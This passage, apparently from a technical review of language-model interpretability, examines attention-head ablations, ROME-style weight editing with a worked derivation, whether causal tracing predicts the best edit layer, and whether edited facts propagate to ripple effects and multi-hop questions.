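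The Qwen models are exceptions. Qwen3-4B lost the format almost completely, so some of its heads probably help produce the template as well as the deductions. Even where the format survives, a low score can have more than one cause. For example, Llama-3.1-8B scored zero on ProntoQA because it kept writing until it reached the length limit without giving an answer.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested general knowledge with MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. In Qwen3-8B and phi-4, disabling the heads for a single decision lowered scores about as much as disabling random heads, but in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B it lowered them more. Disabling all three sets hurt MMLU scores further, though much less than it hurt deduction, so the heads are important for deduction but not used only for it.

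The size of the damage was also hard to predict from a head's role. After the researchers disabled only the heads for deciding when to stop, phi-4 still got 61% of its steps right, while Llama-3.1-8B got 1%.

### Copying a comparison without learning the order

A model can also answer relational questions correctly without computing the relation. Transitive inference means concluding that A ranks above C because A ranks above B and B ranks above C. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on such rankings. Each prompt used a new random ranking of seven items, written here as A to G, and listed every neighbouring pair with a label showing which item ranked higher. The training questions covered only these pairs.

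The model learned to answer questions about pairs that appear in the prompt almost perfectly. On other pairs, such as B and E, it performed no better than chance unless one of the items was first or last in the ranking. It had learned to find the question's pair in the prompt and copy the label next to it, which doesn't work for B and E because that pair isn't in the prompt.

The end items make the model look as if it had partly learned the order. Each has only one neighbour, and A is always the higher item in its pair. A model can therefore tell that A ranks above C without comparing B with either of them.

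Suppose a researcher assumes that this circuit computes the order and tries to move B below D. The new order should be A, C, D, B, E, F, G, so the model should rank both C and D above B. The researcher changes the label that the circuit copies for B and C, and the model then ranks C above B. The edit appears to have worked, but the model's answer for B and D is still a guess because the circuit has no position for B that an edit could change.

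Ablation would not expose the mistake. Geerts and colleagues found that one head in the second layer was essential, and that when they kept it with only one other head, accuracy depended on how strongly the other head matched and copied pairs. But disabling heads that computed an order would also lower accuracy on neighbouring pairs. Only questions about more distant pairs can distinguish copying from computing an order.

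Transformers can learn the order under other conditions. The same architecture learned it when the ranking stayed fixed during training, so the model could store it in its weights. It also learned the order from rankings in the prompt if it had first trained on fitting linear functions, and the researchers then found no match-and-copy circuit. Larger models may use either method. Geerts and colleagues told seven language models to imagine the items on a number line or a circle. Six did better with the number line, but the researchers did not trace the circuits involved.

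### Breaking an answer and choosing a new one

Predicting a particular new answer is a stronger test of an explanation than predicting that ablating certain attention heads will lower accuracy, because almost any explanation that gives those heads a role implies lower accuracy. For example, if a prompt has ten rules and a patch should make the model cite rule 2 instead of rule 3, a model that the patch had merely broken could cite any of the other eight.

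By this standard, Nguyen and colleagues' patches are better evidence than their ablations, since the patches moved the model towards a choice the researchers had specified. However, the patch acts just before the model writes its choice, and the choice comes from the other prompt, so the patch may carry over a finished decision instead of changing how the model reaches one. Bertolazzi and colleagues' steering leaves a similar doubt. In the best layers, the validity direction reversed nearly every verdict, whereas a model answering at random would have kept about half of them. But those layers are near the output, where the direction may only change which word the model is about to write.

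One experiment in *A Implies B* avoids this problem. The researchers swapped the order of the two rules, which keeps the correct answer as A, and patched only the keys that the rule-locating heads use to find a rule. The heads should then attend to the wrong rule and push the model towards D, although D was the answer to neither prompt. Gemma-2-9B's preference for A over D fell as predicted, and the keys with the largest effects belonged to the rule-locating heads. They measured how far the preference fell, but not how often the model switched to D.

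Another experiment made B true instead of A. In Mistral-7B, patching the keys for one group of fact-processing heads moved the model about 34% of the way from A to B. If the model's preferences in the two prompts are equally strong, its answer changes only at about 50%, so this patch usually wouldn't change it.

The same study also trained a three-layer transformer on these problems and found a direction that switches it between the two kinds of rule. The direction is present when the question concerns the rule with one premise, "D implies E". Subtracting it made the model consistently give the correct first letter for the other rule, "A or B implies C".

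Adding the direction to questions about C should have had the opposite effect. The last layer did shift more than 95% of its attention to the letter in question, as it normally does for the one-premise rule. But the model failed to answer D in more than 90% of cases, so checking only the attention pattern would have made both edits look successful. The second layer computes D and stores it at the letter's position when the question is about E, but it probably doesn't store D there when the question is about C, so the last layer has nothing to copy.

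## Editing a stored fact in the weights, and whether its location matters

To make a model permanently place Tokyo in France, a researcher has to change some of its weights, and the natural plan is to find the weights that store the fact and edit those. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which follows this plan. The models used in the paper are small and old by now, but several later editing methods build on ROME.

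### Finding the fact

Meng and colleagues located facts by causal tracing, a form of denoising. They added random noise to the vectors for a prompt's subject, such as "The Space Needle" in "The Space Needle is in downtown", which removed the information the model needed to identify the subject. They then restored one activation to its value from the uncorrupted prompt and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" rose.

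They traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring late layers at the last token of the prompt raised it a great deal, as expected, because the model has nearly computed the answer by then. The new finding was that the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name also matter. Restoring the residual stream there in layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points. Most of this effect came through the MLPs. Restoring their outputs over ten neighbouring layers recovered 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

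Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these layers could store any fact equally well.

### Writing a new fact into one matrix

An MLP contains two matrices. The first turns the residual stream into a list of neuron activations, and the second turns those into the MLP's output. ROME treats the second matrix as a lookup table. The input is a key that identifies the subject, and the output is a value that carries information about the subject. (These keys and values are unrelated to those of attention heads.) One matrix can hold many such pairs if the keys differ enough.

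To make the model place Tokyo in France, a researcher needs a key for Tokyo, $k_*$, and a new value, $v_*$. To get the key, the researcher runs the model on "Tokyo" preceded by each of 50 short random texts, and averages the input to the MLP's second matrix at the last token of the name. To get the value, the researcher keeps the weights fixed and uses gradient descent to find the MLP output that makes "France" most likely. The optimisation also penalises changes in how the model continues "Tokyo is a", so that the model still treats Tokyo as a city. This penalty may be counterproductive for category edits, because "A cat is a" is almost the same as the prompt whose answer the researcher wants to change.

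The last step changes the matrix $W$ so that it returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ while disturbing the old pairs as little as possible. If the columns of $K$ are the old keys and the columns of $V$ are their values, the problem is

$$\min_{\hat W}\ \lVert \hat W K - V\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

The derivation assumes that $W$ already fits the old pairs as well as any matrix could, so that $WKK^{\top} = VK^{\top}$. Adding the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier $\Lambda$ gives $\hat W KK^{\top} = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$. Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing $C$ for $KK^{\top}$, leaves $(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^{\top}$. The constraint then determines $\Lambda$:

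$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, records which directions ordinary keys use most. Its inverse reduces the change along those directions.

Here is a two-dimensional example with invented numbers. The first entry of the output stands for Japan and the second for France, and the model answers with the larger. $W$ is the identity matrix, so each output starts out equal to its key. The old keys are (2, 0) for Osaka and (0, 1) for Paris. Tokyo's key is (2, 1), which gives Japan, and the researcher wants the output (1, 2), which gives France. Then

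$$C = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}k_* = \begin{pmatrix}0.5\\1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-0.5\\0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.75&-0.5\\0.25&1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The table adds a fourth city, Kyoto, which was not among the old keys and whose own key is close to Tokyo's.

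| City | Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | (2, 1) | (2, 1), Japan | (1, 2), France |
| Osaka | (2, 0) | (2, 0), Japan | (1.5, 0.5), Japan |
| Paris | (0, 1) | (0, 1), France | (−0.5, 1.5), France |
| Kyoto | (2, 0.8) | (2, 0.8), Japan | (1.1, 1.7), France |

The edit moves Tokyo and leaves Osaka and Paris in their countries, but it takes Kyoto along. The formula shows why. Any other key $k$ receives a fixed share of Tokyo's change:

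$$\text{share} = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The share is 0.5 for Osaka and Paris and 0.9 for Kyoto. A researcher can calculate it before making the edit and use it to forecast spillover. However, the forecast covers only one layer's output, and later layers may amplify or cancel the change.

ROME inserts one fact at a time. MEMIT, published by the same group later in 2022, solves a similar least-squares problem for thousands of facts at once and spreads the update over several layers. AlphaEdit adds a stricter constraint, restricting the update to the null space of the keys to be preserved, so that the change gives zero for those keys. This would rule out any edit in the example above, because Osaka's and Paris's keys span both dimensions. A real MLP leaves room for edits because it has thousands of dimensions, some of which ordinary keys barely use.

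### How well the edits work

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of 21,919 false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". After each edit, they checked whether the model ranked the new answer above the old one on the edited prompt and on paraphrases, and whether it kept the original answer for similar subjects. The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL.

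| Editor | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Each kind of fine-tuning either changes the model's outputs for similar subjects or fails to carry over to paraphrases, while ROME does well on both measures. The results were similar on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Each edit works in only one direction. Changing the landmark that the model associates with Seattle does not change the city it associates with the Space Needle, which needs a separate edit.

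The researchers also ran ROME at every combination of layer and token. It worked best in the middle layers at the subject's last token, where causal tracing had found the largest effects, and they took this to confirm that the facts are stored there. But the comparison used averages over many facts. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, it should predict which layer is best for editing each individual fact.

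### Tracing does not predict the best layer

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether a fact's location matters for editing it in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They took 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J completes correctly. Tracing placed many of these facts outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit (layers 4 to 9), for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They then used ROME to edit each fact at nine layers. They scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved, and compared this score with the tracing effect at the same layer.

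At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, edits worked slightly less well on facts with a stronger tracing effect there (correlation −0.13). In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Regressions over all layers gave the same picture:

| Information used to predict the score | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

This is partly a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation among the other layers for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with MEMIT and with two versions of constrained fine-tuning. Besides inserting a false fact, they also tried erasing the true one, strengthening it, and making the model give the answer it had given under noise. In a final variant, which most resembles causal tracing, they added noise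 to the subject and trained the model to give the right answer anyway.

Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Although much of the variance was still unexplained, adding the tracing effect never explained more than a further 3.2%. The tracing effect added the most in the variant designed to resemble tracing, but even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

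Hase and colleagues suggest that this happens because an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Since every layer adds to the residual stream, an edit in layer 6 can write enough "France" into Tokyo's vector to outweigh the "Japan" that layers 16 to 20 add. ROME's search for $v_*$ is well suited to finding a value that does this, because it scores each candidate by the model's final answer, which includes the effect of the later layers.

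This explanation is close to the original conjecture that any middle layer could store any fact. So tracing may identify the right kind of component and the right token but not the right layer. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped reveal the role of MLPs at the subject's last token. But they find the override puzzling, because rearranging a transformer's layers usually damages it badly, which suggests that where information enters the stream should matter.

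### One good layer for each model

Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited GPT-2 XL, Llama 2-7B and Gemma 3-12B with a refined version of ROME. They tried every layer to find the best one for each fact and the single layer that worked best on average over a whole dataset. Using that single layer for every fact lowered edit success only slightly. On CounterFact, edit success was 98.7% in GPT-2 XL and at least 99.9% in the other two models, compared with 100% for the best layer for each fact. The largest drops were on a dataset with long prompts, where Gemma 3-12B fell from 93.0% with the best layer for each fact to 85.4% with the single layer. A layer chosen by causal tracing reached only 68.2% there.

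The layers where edits worked well were largely the same across datasets but differed between models. To choose a layer without trial edits, Datta and colleagues computed each layer's weight gradients for the old and new answers, took their dot product, and picked the layer with the highest total over a sample of facts. On one question-answering dataset, edits to Gemma 3-12B at this layer succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 82% for randomly chosen layers. The choice of layer can therefore matter a good deal, but a researcher can make it once per model instead of tracing each fact.

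Choosing layers separately for each input brings mixed results. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared this method with choosing layers by causal tracing, in a version of Gemma 3 that also takes images. Choosing layers for each input raised edit success from 95.2% to 96.0%, but lowered generality from 93.3% to 91.1% and slightly lowered locality.

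### A successful edit is weak evidence of location

If an edit can work in many places, its success in one of them doesn't show that the model stores the information there. Wang and Veitch (2025) make this argument in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, though they study edits that change truthfulness rather than stored facts. Earlier researchers had trained simple classifiers to find the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a vector to the output of those heads made the model more truthful. Wang and Veitch first confirmed that the same procedure had much less effect at random heads, which would normally be strong evidence that the chosen heads are special.

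Wang and Veitch then replaced the simple vector with the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using a form of low-rank fine-tuning confined to those heads. Editing the 16 chosen heads now worked about as well as fine-tuning all the heads, but editing random sets often worked just as well. Even a single head could be enough. Of 24 heads picked at random, five matched the full fine-tuning when edited alone, and the classifiers had singled out none of these five. The original difference between chosen and random heads therefore came largely from a weak editing method.

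The experiment concerns attention heads and a broad behaviour, so it doesn't directly test whether MLPs store facts. But the same objection applies to ROME, which also fits its value vector to produce the desired answer. It applies less to the filter-head patches described earlier, because they insert queries that the model itself computed on another prompt.

### When the location does matter

Causal tracing measures effects on the final answer, so it may favour components that only help express a fact. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) looked for the earlier step in which the model retrieves the fact. They used a dataset of 1,567 athletes and their sports with Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They used simple classifiers to predict each athlete's sport from the activations after every layer. They then selected the MLPs in the layers where accuracy rose quickly,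 which is where the model adds the sport to its representation of the athlete.

They then fine-tuned only those MLPs to assign 16 or 64 athletes to the wrong sport, and compared the results with those from editing components chosen by other methods, including causal tracing and random selection. The training prompts all had the form "Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of". When the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions, only the edits to the lookup layers carried over meaningfully, with an edit success more than 40% higher than any alternative's.

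Guo and colleagues also tested whether the original facts were still in the weights. They retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes, then measured accuracy on the other half. Knowing one athlete's sport is little help in predicting another's, so a model that recovers the untrained half probably never lost those facts. After edits guided by causal tracing, the models recovered as much as 63% of the lost accuracy, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Classifiers could also still identify the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly after the tracing-guided edits.

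The advantage did not appear in every test. When the researchers changed every athlete in one sport to golf, most choices of which component to edit worked about equally well. The retraining test was informative only for the task with 16 or 64 athletes, because on the other tasks the models relearned too easily or hardly at all. Guo and colleagues also found, in agreement with Hase and colleagues, that edits guided by causal tracing often did no better than updating the whole model.

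The two studies mostly measure different things. Hase and colleagues tested whether the model gives the new answer to the edited question or a close paraphrase, and edits at many locations can achieve that. Guo and colleagues tested whether the new answer survives a change of format and whether the old fact is gone, and location matters much more for those results. An edit that only overrides the old fact leaves it in place, so another prompt or further training may bring it back.

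In an ordinary model, nobody knows for certain where a fact is stored. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by planting facts in known weights. The researchers trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on invented people's details, such as phone numbers and birthplaces. They divided the people into groups, and training on each group could change only a randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights assigned to that group. Current methods for removing knowledge mostly changed the wrong weights. The models' answers suggested that the details were gone, but attacks could bring them back. When the researchers specified which weights to change, a simple gradient-based method removed the details thoroughly and resisted the attacks.

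This is the clearest evidence that knowing the location can help, but the case is artificial because the training forced each group's details into separate weights. Ordinary training has no such restriction, so a fact about Tokyo may share its weights with many other facts.

### Editing the circuit that holds a hierarchy

Most of this evidence comes from facts with one subject and one answer. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that researchers favour such facts because they are easy to edit and score, and that findings about them may not apply to other kinds of learning. Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024) tested category facts directly in *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing*. They tried to change 198 such facts in the smallest GPT-2 model, for example from "A British Shorthair is a kind of cat" to "A British Shorthair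 is a kind of dog".

The researchers first turned the facts into a classification task, in which the model had to label "A cat is a kind of animal" as true and "A cat is a kind of plant" as false. They then trained a mask to remove individual weights that the model didn't need for this task, until only a set share remained as the circuit. Next, they restored the model's normal output layer and fine-tuned only the circuit on the new facts, holding all other weights at zero. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the rest of the network with the circuit held at zero.

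The table gives the median probability of the new answer after the edit, converted from the log probabilities that Ge and colleagues report.

| Share of weights in the circuit | Editing the circuit | Editing the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.042% | 98.7% |
| 35% | 0.030% | 90.5% |
| 25% | 0.025% | 90.5% |
| 15% | 0.009% | 90.6% |
| 5% | 0.009% | 90.7% |

Fine-tuning barely installed the new facts in the circuit that held the hierarchy but easily installed them in the rest of the network, so the circuit was not the best place to edit the hierarchy. Before the edits, the 50% circuit had also given the true answers a higher probability than the other half of the network did. A random half of the weights showed no such difference from its complement, so the resistance depends at least partly on which weights the mask selected.

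The smaller circuits were harder to edit, which Ge and colleagues take as a sign that these circuits contain the relevant knowledge in a purer form. But a 5% circuit also has far fewer weights to adjust than the 95% outside it, and the two sides are equal in size only at 50%. Comparing the 5% circuits with random circuits of the same size would be fairer.

The effect is also not specific to hierarchies, since a circuit selected for a grammar task, matching words like "this" and "these" to the right nouns, also did better on the true category facts and resisted the edits. Overlap between circuits may partly explain this. Circuits for different tasks, each containing 5% of the model's weights, shared 13% to 18% of their weights, where chance would give 5%.

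The design limits what we can conclude about editing a working model. The experiment covers one very small model and one editing method. The circuits come from a classification task, and the weights that matter for labelling a sentence true or false may differ from those that matter for completing it. Most importantly, setting the other weights to zero creates a network that nobody would use. The intact model was easier to edit than either half, so the two halves evidently work together when the model learns a new fact.

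### Which levels of a hierarchy resist editing

The same three researchers had built their dataset for an earlier study, *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?* (2024). The dataset contains 99 chains such as British Shorthair, cat, animal. Each chain has a specific fact to change (the British Shorthair becomes a kind of dog) and an abstract one (the cat becomes a kind of plant). In that study, they applied ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and LoRA to GPT-2 Large, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

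Ge and colleagues conclude that abstract facts are generally harder to edit, but their results support this in only 3 of the 12 combinations of model and editor: MEMIT on both GPT-2 models and ROME on GPT-2 XL. They tested only whether abstract facts were harder. In five other combinations, including fine-tuning and LoRA on both GPT-2 models, the p-value was between 0.95 and 0.99, so the abstract facts were probably easier. Predictions of editing difficulty based only on a fact's level in the hierarchy would therefore often be wrong.

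The probability the model gave the new answer before the edit predicted more consistently how well the edit would work. In all 12 combinations, edits on CounterFact worked less well when this probability was lower, although the correlations ranged from 0.64 for MEMIT on GPT-2 Large to 0.06 for ROME on GPT-J. On the category facts, the correlations for fine-tuning and LoRA were between 0.45 and 0.89, but ROME and MEMIT again showed no clear relationship on GPT-J. Researchers can measure this probability in advance, so it could help predict which edits will fail, at least for fine-tuning.

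Ge and colleagues suggest that abstract facts might be harder to edit because more facts depend on them. For example, if an edit changes cats into plants, the British Shorthair should become a plant too. But they scored only the edited sentence, and popular editing methods usually leave the dependent facts unchanged.

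## Whether the consequences of an edited fact follow

If an edit makes a model classify the Siamese, a breed of cat, as a dog, the model should say that a Siamese barks instead of meowing, but still say that it has four legs, as both cats and dogs do. Researchers use the term "ripple effects" for changes that should follow logically from an edit, such as the change from meowing to barking. Ripple effects are a good test of prediction because the new category determines in advance what they should be.

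### Inheriting the properties of a new category

The edits in TAXI are all of this kind. Powell and colleagues made them on Llama 2-7B in three ways: fine-tuning, ROME, and a line in the prompt asking the model to imagine that a Siamese was a kind of dog. The model then had to complete sentences such as "A sound a Siamese makes is", with bark, chirp, meow and moo as the options. Nineteen people, also told to imagine the new category, answered 100 questions each.

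| | Edit success | Properties that should change | Properties that should stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3% | 14% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning | 98% | 23% | 73% |
| ROME | 78% | 43% | 76% |
| Line in the prompt | 100% | 47% | 91% |
| People | – | 86% | 91% |

Fine-tuning almost always installs the new category, but the model scores only 23% on the properties that should change with it, no better than guessing, which would score about 25%. The score was 14% before the edit, and the rise may only mean that the edit weakened the old answer. ROME does much better on these properties, but still only half as well as people. Its 76% on properties that should stay the same is unremarkable, because the unedited model already scored 78%.

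Stating the new category in the prompt gives the fairest comparison with people, who also had it in front of them. This method changes no weights, yet Llama 2-7B got only 47% of the changed properties right, so the weight edit didn't necessarily cause ROME's low score. This small model from 2023 often fails to draw the conclusion even when the prompt states the premise, and a more capable model might do better with either method.

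Unusual breeds were slightly easier than familiar ones (45% against 40% for ROME). ROME failed almost completely on reversed questions such as "One type of dog is a", as expected, since its edits work in only one direction. The line in the prompt scored 100% on them, but Powell and colleagues suspect that this is trivial, because the prompt has just mentioned the Siamese, which makes the name a likely continuation.

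### Questions that need several facts

RippleEdits, a benchmark from 2023, tests consequences of an edit that depend on other facts. It has four tasks in which related answers should change and two in which they should not. For instance, if an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, the model should infer that he speaks Arabic. In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe that editing methods typically got more than 90% of the edited facts right but struggled to reach 50% on even the simplest RippleEdits task.

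The other benchmark, MQuAKE, contains questions that chain two to four facts, at least one of them edited. One edit makes the American baseball player Eddie Mathews a citizen of the United Kingdom, and the question asks for the capital of the country he was a citizen of. The answer should change from Washington to London.

Later editing methods did not solve this problem. *CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After ROME edits, the model answered 86% of the single-step questions correctly but only 16% of the chained ones. The figures were 74% and 10% for MEMIT, and 64% and 9% for AlphaEdit, the newest of the three. Some of the wrong answers also differed from the pre-edit answers. When asked for the capital of Mathews's country, the model answered "Moscow" after the MEMIT edit and "Birmingham" after the AlphaEdit one.

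### How much of the direct success is real

Even the high scores on the edited facts depend on how researchers test them. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six editing methods to correct Llama-2-7b-chat's wrong answers to questions. The edited models gave the right answer 38.5% of the time on average in ordinary question answering, compared with about 96% on the usual tests in editing research.

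Most of the gap comes from two features of the usual tests. They use teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier tokens of an answer before scoring the next one, so one mistake can't lead to another. They also cut the output off at the length of the right answer. One edited model, asked when April Fools' Day ends, wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", which counts as correct when cut off after "April 1st". In Llama-3-8B, letting the model finish its answer lowered ROME's success from 95% to 48%, or from 78% to 56% when the prompt also contained task instructions.

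The size of the drop varies a lot between editors and datasets. ROME's success on CounterFact in Llama-3-8B fell only from 99.9% to 87.7%, so its direct edits often work. But after 1,000 ROME edits in a row, each of the three models that Yang and colleagues tested answered about one edited question in a thousand correctly. A version of fine-tuning did best, at 40% on average.

Yang and colleagues tested only the edited facts, not what follows from them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, come closer by testing whether an edit changes a fact or merely makes a word more likely after a name. They made 2,000 edits with each of nine editors. One edit changed the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English, and the edited model then had to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not".

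After MEMIT edits from CounterFact, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the new answer to 98% of plain prompts and 69% of negated ones. When Liu and colleagues instead trained the edit on the negated sentence, "is not English", the model completed the plain sentence with "English" 82% of the time.

The second result makes sense because these editors change the vector at the last token of the name. The model computes that vector before it reads "is" or "is not", and the method doesn't require the edit's effect to depend on those words.

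The first result is harder to interpret because Liu and colleagues give no figures for unedited models on the negated prompts, and language models may often ignore "not" even without editing. The failure is also less general than they claim. They write that all nine editors collapse on all four datasets, but on one of the four, Llama gave the new answer to only 4% to 8% of negated prompts, compared with 65% to 78% of plain ones.

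Their true-or-false test is more informative. The researchers asked the model whether the new statement was true, and left out statements it called true both before and after the edit, so an edit with no effect would score about zero. After MEMIT edits, Llama-3-8B-Instruct judged 65% of the remaining CounterFact statements true and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 37%, though both had produced the new answer directly more than 90% of the time. Many edits therefore don't carry over even when the model needs no further fact, only a different way of expressing the edited one, which is about the shortest ripple effect possible.

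### Two steps in different places

To answer a chained question, a model must find an intermediate answer, the bridging entity, and then use it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They explain its activations in terms of features, patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. For this prompt, one group of features stood for Texas and another for the instruction to name a capital.

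If the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, replacing Texas with another state should change the answer to that state's capital. The replacement should have little effect on the answer if the model has only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. The researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento", according to DeepLearning.AI's summary, *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*.

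This swap puts California exactly where the second step reads the state. It is harder to get the same result with a weight edit that moves Dallas to California, because the edit acts earlier, on the name "Dallas", and the change then has to reach the second step in time to be used.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied when the bridging entity and the answer appear in six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", for example, the bridging entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They took the vector at a given token and layer and inserted it into a separate prompt that asks for a description of whatever the vector represents. If the model described John Lennon, the vector encoded information about him.

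When the 32-layer Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridging entity, such as Lennon, first appeared at the end of "Imagine" around layer 9, on average. The final answer appeared at the last token around layer 14. When the model knew both facts but failed to combine them, the bridging entity appeared later, around layer 12. In two of the six models, however, it appeared slightly earlier in the failures than in the correct answers.

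Biran and colleagues suspected that in these failures the second step begins too late, in layers that no longer contain the fact it needs. They therefore took a vector from a later layer, put it into an earlier one at the same token, and let the model continue from there. This repaired 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token. But these figures assume the best pair of layers for each question. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs to try, so a patch could succeed by chance, and nobody would know in advance which pair to use.

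### Why an edit misses the second step

Yao and colleagues used the same account to explain why edits fail. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the bridging entity typically appears at the end of the first step around layer 6, reaches the last token around layer 13, and leads to an answer around layer 19. They confirmed that the second step uses this entity by replacing it with another. In a question about the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, replacing France with China at the last token should change the answer to the renminbi. Such swaps worked in 85% of cases in Llama and 97% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Replacing the relation, to get France's capital instead of its currency, worked only about 55% of the time.

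ROME's change, here in layer 5, takes effect only when the vector for the edited subject passes through that layer. Suppose someone edits the capital of the United Kingdom and then asks for the capital of Mathews's country. The question doesn't name the United Kingdom, so the model has to derive it. By the time the derived country reaches the last token, the computation there has already passed layer 5. The model therefore looks up the capital in later layers that still contain the old fact.

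Editors that change late layers should have the opposite problem. WISE, for example, stores new facts in a copy of a late MLP matrix and switches to it when the input resembles an edited one. If the edited fact is Mathews's citizenship, the earlier layers have used the old country before the computation reaches WISE's matrix. So ROME should do better when the edited fact comes first in the chain, and WISE when it comes second. The table shows accuracy on the chained questions.

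| Editor | Llama, first fact edited | Llama, second fact edited | Qwen, first fact edited | Qwen, second fact edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 16.7% | 7.8% | 10.6% | 8.3% |
| WISE | 49.9% | 67.4% | 8.3% | 33.6% |

All four comparisons go in the predicted direction, although ROME's difference in Qwen is small. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because ROME fails on more than 80% of questions even when the edited fact comes first. In some of these failures, the model may answer without an intermediate step. If it associates Mathews directly with Washington, changing his country won't change the capital it gives. The steering experiments on Tokyo raised the same possibility for countries and continents.

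### Training the model to use the new fact

Yao and colleagues designed CaKE (circuit-aware knowledge editing) to get a new fact into both stages. If the edit makes a person a citizen of Japan, CaKE first generates plain statements of that fact and several paraphrases. It then adds two kinds of exercise, which another language model writes from templates.

In the first kind of exercise, the person is an intermediate answer. The model is told who is wearing red, blue and green, and is asked for the citizenship of the person in green. It has to work out who that is before it can use the new fact, so the fact must be available in later layers. In the second kind, the new fact is the intermediate answer. The model is told that a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and is asked which page mentions the person's country. The colours and page numbers are arbitrary, so the exercises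 don't reveal the answers to the benchmark's questions.

Finally, CaKE uses all this text to train a low-rank correction in every layer. The circuit therefore determines what the model is trained on, but not which weights change.

On one version of MQuAKE, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 57% accuracy on chained questions with CaKE, compared with 25% with low-rank fine-tuning on the plain facts and 37% with the best other editor. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed. The gain over plain fine-tuning was smaller in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 (63% against 50%), perhaps because larger models make better use of new facts anyway. The plain fine-tuning also included no reasoning exercises, so it isn't clear how much of CaKE's gain came from the circuit analysis. Other multi-step exercises, written without any knowledge of layers, might have helped as much.

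### Restricting the edit to the circuit

MCircKE uses the circuit more directly. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) found that chained questions engage many components in the middle and late layers that the corresponding single-step questions don't. In GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, the median layer was 23 for heads that mainly helped recover the bridging entity and 31 for heads that mainly helped produce the final answer. An edit to components found with a single-step question would miss many of the components that chained questions engage.

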